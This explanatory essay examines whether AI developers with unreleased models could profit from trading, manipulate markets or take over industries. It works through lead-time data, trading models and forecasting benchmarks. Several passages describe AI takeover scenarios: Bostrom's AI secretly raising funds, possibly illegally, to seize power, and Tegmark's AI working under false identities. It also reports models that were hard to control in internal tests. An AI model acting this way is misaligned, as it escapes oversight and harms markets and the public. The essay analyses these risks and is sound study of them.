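# How holders of unreleased AI systems could manipulate markets or take over industries

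## The claim and the market terms it depends on

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. Large AI developers all do this for a while. They train a model, test it, and have their own staff use it before selling access to outsiders. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe models being used internally for months before release. They think some may never be released, since a company has little reason to give competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. A developer's private lead is the gap, in ability and in months, between its internal model and the best model that others can use.

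Some researchers fear that a developer whose unreleased AI systems were far ahead of everyone else's would gain economic power. It could beat the financial markets, and perhaps manipulate them, or it could enter one industry after another and drive out the existing firms. People often conflate these two scenarios, although they work by different means and harm different people.

### Apollo Research's argument

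The fullest recent statement of this claim comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a few "superstar" firms "could outcompete any human-based enterprise in virtually any sector". At its strongest, the claim is that a company with a hidden AI workforce, better and cheaper than people at almost any intellectual task, could pick an industry, undercut everyone in it and use the profits to take over the next, before rivals or governments understood what was happening.

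The argument starts with a developer using its model for AI research, because AI researchers are its scarcest labour. This produces a better model, which takes over the research and does it faster. Stix and colleagues give an illustration in which ordinary progress cuts the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. The automated laboratory cuts it to a ninth each year, so it makes a normal year's progress in six months.

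The argument that a company's AI lead would bring it economic dominance depends on two premises. The first is that the lead stays hidden. If the gains come from better software, the company need not build visible new data centres, and outsiders have no public product to test for the change. The second is that nothing constrains how the company uses its lead. It can copy its AI workers at will and run them day and night. Regulators work at human speed and tend to write rules after the event, and trade unions have little power over a firm that employs hardly anyone.

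This scenario concerns future systems. Stix and colleagues acknowledge how little anyone outside the companies knows about internal deployment, and they give no figure for how fast a company could take over a sector. Their passage is also about displacing firms, so it doesn't support the claim about financial markets. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with taking over an industry. A company that hid its model would still struggle to hide the takeover, because every customer it won would be one that another firm had lost. It could prepare in secret, but to hide the takeover as well, it would have to conceal who owned the winning firms.

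### Earlier versions

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, imagined this in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), in a story that the magazine Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret group within a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI that excels at programming other AIs. The group first has it do small paid jobs under thousands of false names on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. The team earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on rented computing, and its money doubles every eight hours until it makes about $1 million a day, since making more would draw attention.

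The Omegas then consider investing in the stock market but decide against it. New rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) limit their options, and they could earn more by selling their own products, even if their investment returns were far above other investors'. They start an animation company instead, with invented suppliers in remote towns, and after three months it takes in over $100 million a day. Later, start-ups all over the world release better batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots. The Omegas control them all through intermediaries without anyone noticing.

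Tegmark chose the growth rates in the story, so it doesn't show what a real developer could earn. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a plot summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, that no other team on Earth comes close during all this time. Without that assumption, the Omegas would have competitors in animation within months. The story is more useful for its obstacles, because Tegmark could have invented any numbers but still had the easy money run out and ranked trading below selling things as a way to earn money.

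In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) had earlier asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. He lists economic productivity among six abilities that might matter, because a system that out-earns everyone else can buy influence, services and more hardware. In his takeover scenario, the AI itself takes over, rather than its owner, and it raises funds for this, legally or illegally, while still in hiding. He briefly mentions market manipulation as one way to gain power without inventing new weapons, but he does not explain how it would work and warns that such methods might be needlessly slow.

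A researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, worked out an economic route to Bostrom's decisive advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). An appendix considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the best AI. This would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, after adjusting for quality. But production also takes factories and machines, so the company would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion.

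If the company starts with $1 trillion of equipment that can build more equipment, and has nine months before a rival catches up, the equipment must double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. The author expected a doubling time of about a year soon after the arrival of human-level AI, and at that pace the same growth would take almost nine years. According to a later note in the piece, fast enough growth is more plausible if the company has the much stronger AI that might follow a burst of automated research. Overall, the author considered the scenario "plausible" but unlikely.

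Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general case against such scenarios in a guest note for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more to their owners when sold widely. He also argued that a small group with a better tool will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the tool makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

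That figure is strong evidence against outgrowing the world economy, but much weaker evidence against taking over one industry, where the competing firms are far smaller. Developers have also grown. According to Delaney and Acharya, the cost of training one leading model was approaching Christiano's billion dollars by 2025.

### Trading, manipulation and competition

Suppose a developer's internal model predicts from delivery records that a chain of shops is about to report bad sales. The developer could use that prediction in several ways.

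It could bet on a fall in the chain's shares. That would make it an informed trader, someone whose knowledge or prediction of an asset's value is more accurate than the market price. The people who buy the shares from it lose because they pay too much. Professional dealers who lose in this way recover the money by offering everyone slightly worse prices. But the share price also reaches a realistic level sooner, which helps whoever trades next. Trading on one's own analysis is generally lawful, but the law may forbid a trade based on material non-public information, meaning unpublished information that would matter to a reasonable investor. AI developers acquire some unusual information of this kind. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that whoever first learns that a market-moving technology has become feasible can profit by trading before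 others find out.

The developer could also place the same bet and then flood social media with invented reports of empty shops. This is market manipulation, which is conduct meant to create a false price or a false impression of supply or demand. American, British and EU law all prohibit it. Anyone who sells at the false price loses, as does the chain if it has to raise money while its shares are down, and nobody else gets a better price in return.

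The developer could instead leave the shares alone and open a cheaper chain of its own. The old chain's owners and staff would lose, but shoppers would gain, at least until the newcomer has no competitors left and can raise its prices. Competition law mostly allows this, however much the old chain loses. It may intervene where a dominant firm wins by foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers that they need to compete.

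Evidence that someone can beat the market says little about whether they can manipulate prices or take over an industry. A fund that beats the market for ten years has shown that it knows something other investors don't, but that record is no evidence that it has ever manipulated a price or that it could run a supermarket.

### How a price forms

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. A trade takes place when someone accepts an offer on the list, and the "price" in the news is usually just the price of the latest trade. Here is a small order book for an imaginary company:

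| Offers to buy | Shares wanted | Offers to sell | Shares on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.90 | 200 | $100.10 | 200 |
| $99.50 | 300 | $100.50 | 300 |
| $99.00 | 500 | $101.00 | 500 |

A trader who wants 1,000 shares at once has to take every offer in the right-hand half and pay $100,670, or $100.67 a share, although the shares seemed to cost about $100 a moment earlier. The extra 67 cents comes from price impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price against that trader. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb large orders without much price impact. If the share were very liquid, there might be 100,000 on sale at $100.10, and the trader's order would barely move the price.

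Price impact limits the profit from a correct forecast. If the trader correctly expects the shares to reach $105 tomorrow, the purchase earns $4,330. If the right price is $100.50, the trader can profit only on the first 200 shares, and makes $80. A better forecast does not increase the number of shares on sale. When other people watching the book see a burst of buying, they also suspect that the buyer knows something and raise their prices.

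Many people are willing to sell to a trader who may know more than they do because their reasons for selling are unrelated to the asset's value. For example, they may need cash to buy a house. Informed traders earn much of their profit from these "noise traders", directly or through dealers. If everyone in the market were an expert, traders would soon stop making offers.

The same book shows why it is hard to make money just by moving a price. Suppose the trader has no special information, buys the 1,000 shares to drive the price up to $101, and then sells them to the buyers on the left, whose offers have not changed. The sale brings in $99,330, so the round trip loses $1,340. To profit, the trader needs other people to see the rise and start buying at the higher prices.

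Short selling lets a trader profit when a share price falls. The trader borrows 1,000 shares and sells them, in this example for $99,330. If the price drops to $95, the trader buys the shares back for about $95,000, returns them, and keeps the difference minus a fee to the lender. If the price doubles instead, the trader loses over $100,000, and the possible loss has no upper limit because the price can keep rising.

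Leverage means trading with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $20,670 and borrows $80,000 to buy the 1,000 shares makes about 21% before interest if the price rises to $105, compared with about 4% for a trader using only their own money. A fall to $80 wipes out the stake. Well before that, the lender will usually demand more cash or sell the shares, and selling them pushes the price down further. A trader can therefore go bankrupt before the price reaches the level they correctly predicted.

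### What any mechanism needs

These scenarios and the arithmetic of the order book imply that a developer needs a lead, a way to turn it into money, enough time, and no effective response from anyone else.

The developer has to be ahead in the task that earns the money. A model that is far ahead in mathematics may be no better than a good hedge fund at forecasting oil prices, and the fund may have data the developer lacks. The developer also has to be ahead of every rival, including those with unreleased models of their own.

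Intelligence alone is not enough to turn a lead in AI into money. Trading also requires liquidity and people to trade with, and industry requires complementary assets such as factories, licences, data and distribution. The Omegas reached this limit when they had taken as much piecework as they dared, and the company in Forethought's calculation reaches it when it tries to acquire half of the world's machines.

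Time and the size of the lead can partly substitute for each other, since a developer that is further ahead can get more done before others catch up. How long the developer has depends on how fast its knowledge leaks. Bostrom thought imitation would usually work against a leader, although a follower that falls too far behind may no longer be able to use what the leader has found.

Competitors, customers, exchanges or governments can respond. Bostrom observed that a front-runner may be especially exposed to expropriation, taxation or a forced break-up. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the same reading group, one reader worried about a share-trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before tolerating such dominance. That is an extreme guess, but exchanges do halt trading and brokers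 do drop clients. Stix and colleagues would reply that a response depends on someone noticing in time.

These conditions matter more for some kinds of conduct than for others. An informed trader can profit from a small lead in an afternoon if the market is liquid enough. A manipulator may not need to know more than others about an asset's value, as long as people act on the false price before someone exposes it. Taking over an industry can take years of building, licensing and winning customers, and the lead has to last that whole time, while rivals and governments watch for most of it.

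## How large the private lead is and how long it lasts

The clearest record of a private lead concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic's staff had the model six weeks before the first partner organisations did, and the public got a comparable model nine weeks after that.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | The public |
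| 24 February | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, for cybersecurity only |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, from the rival developer OpenAI | The public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of trusted partners |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| By 14 August | Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic's staff, with no release planned |
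| 1 September (announcement) | OpenAI's Astra | The public "soon", but only trusted testers for its strongest hacking abilities |

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave its reasons in the model's system card, a published account of the model's abilities and risks. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and attackers could have used the same skill. Restricted access of this kind is a stage between internal deployment and general release.

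Anthropic then released the successor model in two forms. According to their joint system card, Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. So in June the public got the successor's general abilities but not its full hacking ability.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for a similar reason, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, the company was ready to release the model broadly, with the limits on hacking described in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies cited safety, though a developer can also have commercial reasons to withhold a model.

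Fifteen weeks is long enough to trade ahead of a launch that will push other firms' shares down, but hardly long enough to open a chain of shops, let alone win most of another chain's customers. A developer can renew its lead, however, with a newer unreleased model. By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

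A developer can stay a few months ahead of rivals for years if it always has its next internal model ready before they match the last one. But it can't count on any particular ability remaining exclusive for that long.

### A lead in hacking

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the size of Mythos' jump in hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fitted a trend to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached the score the trend predicted for about seven months later, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was therefore closer to four months than seven, though the intervals overlap, so this estimate is uncertain.

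Most of these tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts on one simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and no other model completed it.

Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch could not tell how large the lead in it was. In April 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in their software than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

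A lead in writing exploits is weak evidence of a lead in trading if it doesn't even guarantee a lead in finding flaws. A model that writes an exploit can run it, see whether it works and try again. A trader learns only later whether a forecast was right, loses money on mistakes, and profits only where the market price was wrong. The test in Epoch's index closest to finance uses 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw that Anthropic tried it on. That skill could be used to steal cryptocurrency, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a share is worth $100 or $105.

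Running a business takes a wider range of skills than hacking does. Mythos Preview's lead was not limited to hacking, since Anthropic also reported large gains in software engineering and office work. But when Epoch AI gave six newer models tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that the six included the two models that top its index of general ability. High benchmark scores therefore did not guarantee usable work, though unreleased models may do better.

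### The unreleased models of late 2026

The gap may have widened since the summer. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

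OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Slower releases would lengthen the private lead if internal work continued at the same pace, while slower training would shorten it.

The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Public evidence of a lead exists in mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But a model can check a proof as it works, just as it can test an exploit, so this success is also weak evidence of a lead in trading.

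### How fast others catch up

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy, tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance a customer can buy at each price. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and they typically stayed there for only a few months. But a model can reach the frontier by being cheap, so the eight developers do not necessarily all match the best model. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow because a few firms control much of the supply of chips, cloud computing and data.

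Whether open-weight models have an ability is a stricter test of whether it has spread, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the developer can no longer withdraw them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of general ability, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

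The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag in hacking of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely explanation is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not. If so, open-weight models are further behind in ordinary use than the public tests suggest.

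These lags generally start when a closed model is released, so any period of internal use adds to them. Fifteen weeks of private use followed by an average lag of four months would give a developer's staff an ability about seven and a half months before everyone could download a model that has it.

The cost of a given ability also falls fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on five such tests. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could get 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

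The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about five-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 with the leading model today would cost about $77 in a year. A firm under attack from an AI developer could then afford the abilities the attacker had used the year before. This holds only for abilities that someone sells, and the price of reaching a benchmark score differs from the price of finished work.

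*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared over 21,000 posted prices and found a much slower fall. The quality-adjusted price per token, the fragment of text by which developers charge, fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to do the same job. The price per task is what matters to a firm defending its market, so cheaper tokens alone may not let it catch up.

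### What outsiders cannot observe

Several of these measures understate the private lead. The OECD count and the open-weight lags compare models that people outside the developer can use, so they would be the same whether the best internal model was one month ahead or twelve. Outsiders also depend largely on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained much that the company did not have to disclose, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

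Tests can't measure further progress once models score near the maximum. Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete evaluations "no longer capture increases" in its models' capabilities. Outsiders can also judge the wrong version of a model. Some people concluded from published scores that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but those scores came from an early version, while Glasswing partners were using a much stronger one.

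Other errors exaggerate the lead. Where tests no longer help, developers rely on the impressions of their staff, who can be too enthusiastic. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's employees credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that did not hold up on closer inspection, according to system card passages quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Developers also have more reason to publicise a famous proof than a list of problems their model failed to solve. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a motive to appear further ahead than they were, but also to play down any ability that might alarm a government.

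Rivals' in-house systems are the hardest thing to observe. In August 2026, Anthropic had Model 2 and OpenAI had Astra, and the public could use neither. If the two systems were equally good, neither company had a lead over the other, however far ahead of everyone else they both were.

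## Profit from better forecasts of prices

If a developer's internal model forecast share prices better than anyone else could, the developer could profit by trading on the forecasts with its own money. Hedge funds already try to do this. The developer's earnings would depend both on how good the model is and on how much trading is done by noise traders, who buy and sell without real information about what shares are worth.

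### Why markets reward information

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect everything that anyone could find out. If they did, research would cost money but earn nothing, because anyone could get its results for free by looking at the price. People would stop doing research, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must stay slightly wrong, by just enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

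A typical researcher in their model only breaks even, but someone with lower costs can do better. Suppose finding the mispricing of a small company's shares is worth $40,000 a year, but an analyst who could find it costs $50,000, so nobody looks. A developer whose internal model does the analysis for $1,000 makes $39,000, and could repeat this for thousands of small companies. If everyone can buy that model, traders compete until the mispricing is worth little more than the $1,000 it costs to find, and the analysis mostly makes prices more accurate. The profit therefore depends on the developer having a model that other traders don't.

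### What a better forecast is worth

The economist Albert Kyle showed in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) how to calculate the profit of a trader who knows a share's value exactly. The version here allows for an imperfect forecast.

An informed trader, noise traders and dealers trade a stock in a single round. The price starts at p₀. The true value of a share, v, is normally distributed around p₀ with standard deviation σᵥ, the typical gap between the true value and the starting price. Together, the noise traders buy or sell a random number of shares, u, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The informed trader's forecast has a correlation of ρ with the true value, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

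The trader uses the forecast to make a best estimate, m, of the value. If the forecast is weak, m stays close to p₀. In general, the standard deviation of m is ρσᵥ.

The trader then orders x shares. Dealers see only the total order, x + u, so they can't tell informed buying from noise. They raise the price in proportion to the total:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here λ is the price impact of one share. Since the noise averages zero, the trader expects a profit of

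x(m − p₀ − λx)

A larger order earns a profit on more shares but reduces the profit per share. The best order is x = (m − p₀)/2λ, which on average pushes the price halfway to the trader's estimate. It earns (m − p₀)²/4λ, which averages ρ²σᵥ²/4λ over all possible forecasts.

Competition forces the dealers to break even, so the price they set has to be the best estimate of v that anyone could make from the total order. That fixes λ as the covariance of the value and the total order, divided by the variance of the total order:

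λ = (ρ²σᵥ²/2λ) ÷ (ρ²σᵥ²/4λ² + σᵤ²)

The solution is λ = ρσᵥ/2σᵤ. Putting this into the average profit gives

expected profit = ρσᵥσᵤ/2

For a share with a typical surprise of $2 and typical noise trading of 1,000,000 shares, a forecast with ρ = 0.1 gets the direction right about 53% of the time and earns $100,000 on average. Doubling ρ to 0.2 raises these figures to about 56% and $200,000. Perfect foresight earns $1,000,000, and no further gain in intelligence can increase that, because the profit comes from noise traders and a better forecast doesn't make them trade more. Kyle also showed that a trader with perfect foresight who can spread the orders over time earns twice as much, but this profit is also capped.

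The calculation assumes that dealers know how good the trader's forecasts are and set λ accordingly. An improvement is worth more if dealers don't know about it. If ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while dealers keep the old λ, the trader earns $400,000 a round, rather than the $200,000 it would earn if they adjusted λ. The dealers lose $300,000 a round, so they have a strong reason to work out what has changed.

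### When several traders have the same forecast

If N traders receive the same forecast and compete, the same steps give each of them an expected profit of ρσᵥσᵤ/(√N(N + 1)). With ρ = 0.2 in the example above, the profits are:

| Traders with the forecast | Profit for each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $94,300 | $188,600 |
| 5 | $29,800 | $149,100 |
| 10 | $11,500 | $115,000 |
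| 100 | $400 | $39,600 |

A single rival reduces the trader's profit by more than half, because the two share a smaller total gain. The total is smaller because competing traders order more between them, which pushes the price closer to its true value.

A developer can easily lose a lead in trading. Two developers with equally good unreleased models would lose most of their profit by competing with each other. Once a developer releases such a model, or an open-weight model catches up, hundreds of traders could make similar forecasts, and profit would fall further. In practice, traders using the same model have different data and ask it different questions, so profit would fall less steeply than if their forecasts were identical.

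### Renaissance's Medallion fund

The best historical example of a private lead in forecasting prices is Medallion, a hedge fund run by the mathematician Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2018. Its trading gains exceeded $100 billion.

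The edge on each trade was tiny. Robert Mercer, who later became joint head of the firm, reportedly said that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. In Kyle's terms, that is a ρ of about 0.024. Over 10,000 equal bets, that edge would produce 150 more wins than losses on average, and bad luck would wipe out the gain about one time in fifteen. That would almost never happen over a million bets. Medallion earned its returns by making enormous numbers of small trades, and used borrowed money to enlarge them.

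Renaissance closed Medallion to new investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money, keeping the fund for its own staff. It also held the fund to roughly $10 billion by paying out profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against it. If Medallion could have reinvested everything at 66% a year, $10 billion would have become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance's bigger funds for outsiders used slower strategies and did far worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the largest of the outside funds lost about a fifth.

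Medallion is good evidence that a secret lead in forecasting can last for decades, much longer than the months AI developers have kept theirs. But its secrets were trading methods and carefully cleaned data, which rivals could not download or test, whereas AI developers publish a great deal and sell access to their models soon after building them. Medallion also made the most successful forecasters known very rich without giving them control of any market. A developer with a more general lead might get past the $10 billion limit by running many different strategies at once, each with its own limit.

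### How much money a strategy can absorb

A common rule of thumb estimates price impact as a share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses it to charge simulated traders for large orders. If a share moves 2% on a typical day, has $500 million of daily trading, and is forecast to rise by 0.3%, buying $5 million worth (1% of the volume) costs 0.2% in price impact and leaves a profit of $5,000, while buying $11 million worth leaves almost no profit.

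Better forecasts raise the limit. If the forecast rise is 0.6%, the best order is $20 million and the profit is $40,000, eight times as much. Under Kyle's formula, the profit only doubles, because his dealers raise their prices when a trader is better informed. The rule of thumb ignores that response.

Strategies also become less profitable as other investors find them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published methods of predicting share returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). The methods earned 26% less between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% less after publication. The earlier drop roughly indicates how much of the original result was luck. McLean and Pontiff attributed the rest mainly to investors who read the papers and traded on them. A developer that keeps its methods secret avoids that loss unless someone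 else finds them independently.

Existing trading firms have advantages that a clever model does not replace. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs a $30 billion systematic investing business at Jupiter Asset Management, told the trade publication Hedgeweek that his team had been collecting live data for 20 years, including records of what its own trades cost. He said of these records, "Money cannot buy this kind of data". In the same article, *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Chris Taylor of a London trading firm said that signals developed with AI greatly improved historical simulations but added much less in live trading. Taylor also said that AI was poor at coming up with new trading ideas because its training data contains many examples of bad trading research and few or no examples of good research. Both men profit if investors believe that newcomers can't compete.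 A developer could also get around the shortage of data by buying a trading firm or partnering with one.

The trading business is large compared with AI. Jane Street, one of the biggest trading firms, had about $20.5 billion of net trading revenue in 2024, more than five times OpenAI's revenue that year. AI developers have since grown much faster. Rough estimates from 2026 put annual revenue at about $44 billion for Anthropic, up to $50 billion for each of the largest trading firms, and about $200 billion for the trading industry.

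A developer that took a tenth of the industry's revenue would therefore earn $20 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic already made from selling AI. That revenue would still be valuable, because trading firms keep much of their revenue as profit while AI developers spend most of theirs on computing. But even all $200 billion is 0.05% of the $400 trillion of physical capital in Forethought's calculation, so a developer could not use trading income to buy half the world's machines within a few months.

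### AI in forecasting contests

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The win was not just luck, since AI agents held five of the top ten places in the 20 August standings, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

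Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. The professionals' average lead was 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the lead had fallen to 0.26 by summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

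The best forecasting systems mostly come from specialist start-ups, which combine AI models with software that searches for evidence, splits up questions and averages many answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models were about six months behind these systems in November 2026. A developer with the best internal model would therefore not necessarily have the best forecasts, though it could build or buy similar software.

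To make money, a trader also needs forecasts that improve on the price. This is harder than matching good human forecasters, because the price already reflects their views. In Kyle's formula, a system that always agrees with the price has a ρ of zero, however accurate it is.

ForecastBench is a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where the current price or crowd forecast serves as a probability. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It included the caveat that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the result and reported that AI had not matched the company's human forecasters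 in a small sample of client work. Good Judgment sells those people's forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) later compared the same systems with the market price instead of with people. After a correction for the number of entries tested, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably did better. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without seeing the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price made the forecasts worse.

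The superforecasters' median forecast and a system from the start-up Cassi AI came closest to beating the market. Each looks better than the market when tested alone, and outsiders had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so their advantage may be real.

Some people say they already make money this way. One start-up founder in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) claims that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another reports beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believes them, but these are founders' own accounts, and founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it. The Kalshi account could not have kept growing at that pace, because another seven months would have brought it to $114 billion, far more than the people on the other side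 of its bets could lose.

### Back-tests and training data

Much of the published evidence on AI trading comes from back-tests, in which a program trades through past market data as if the future were unknown. It is hard to back-test a language model fairly because its training data may contain the outcome. A model trained on text up to 2025 has processed thousands of articles about Nvidia's share price soaring in 2023. In a back-test covering 2023, it can use what it learned from those articles to buy Nvidia and appear to have predicted the rise.

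The effect is large. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of this research by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. Telling it to ignore later events did not prevent this. In another experiment in the survey, trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51–62% once the test period moved past the end of the training data.

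One remedy is to train a separate model for each year, using only text that existed by that year. A trading strategy built on such models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for strategies built on two unrestricted models. Ren and colleagues infer that at least 54–62% of the apparent skill in that case was genuine.

Wang measured this memory directly by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. A ρ of 0.69 would be worth about $690,000 a round in the example above, but traders can't profit from recalling price moves that have already happened.

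News can also leak future information into a test of a trading rule. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after a headline reports good results and sells it short after bad ones. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test let the rule trade on them before they were published. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

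### Language models as traders

With these leaks closed, Wang ran six small and mid-size models from four developers through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. Each model traded 56 large American shares once a week using prices and headlines. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the general market and well-known investment styles would have earned. The market and those styles explained 78% of the return in the median run. The models' choices did hardly better than random shares from the same sector.

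The benchmark also shows how easily luck can be mistaken for skill. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best and worst models in 2026. A single good year would therefore be weak evidence of a developer's trading ability.

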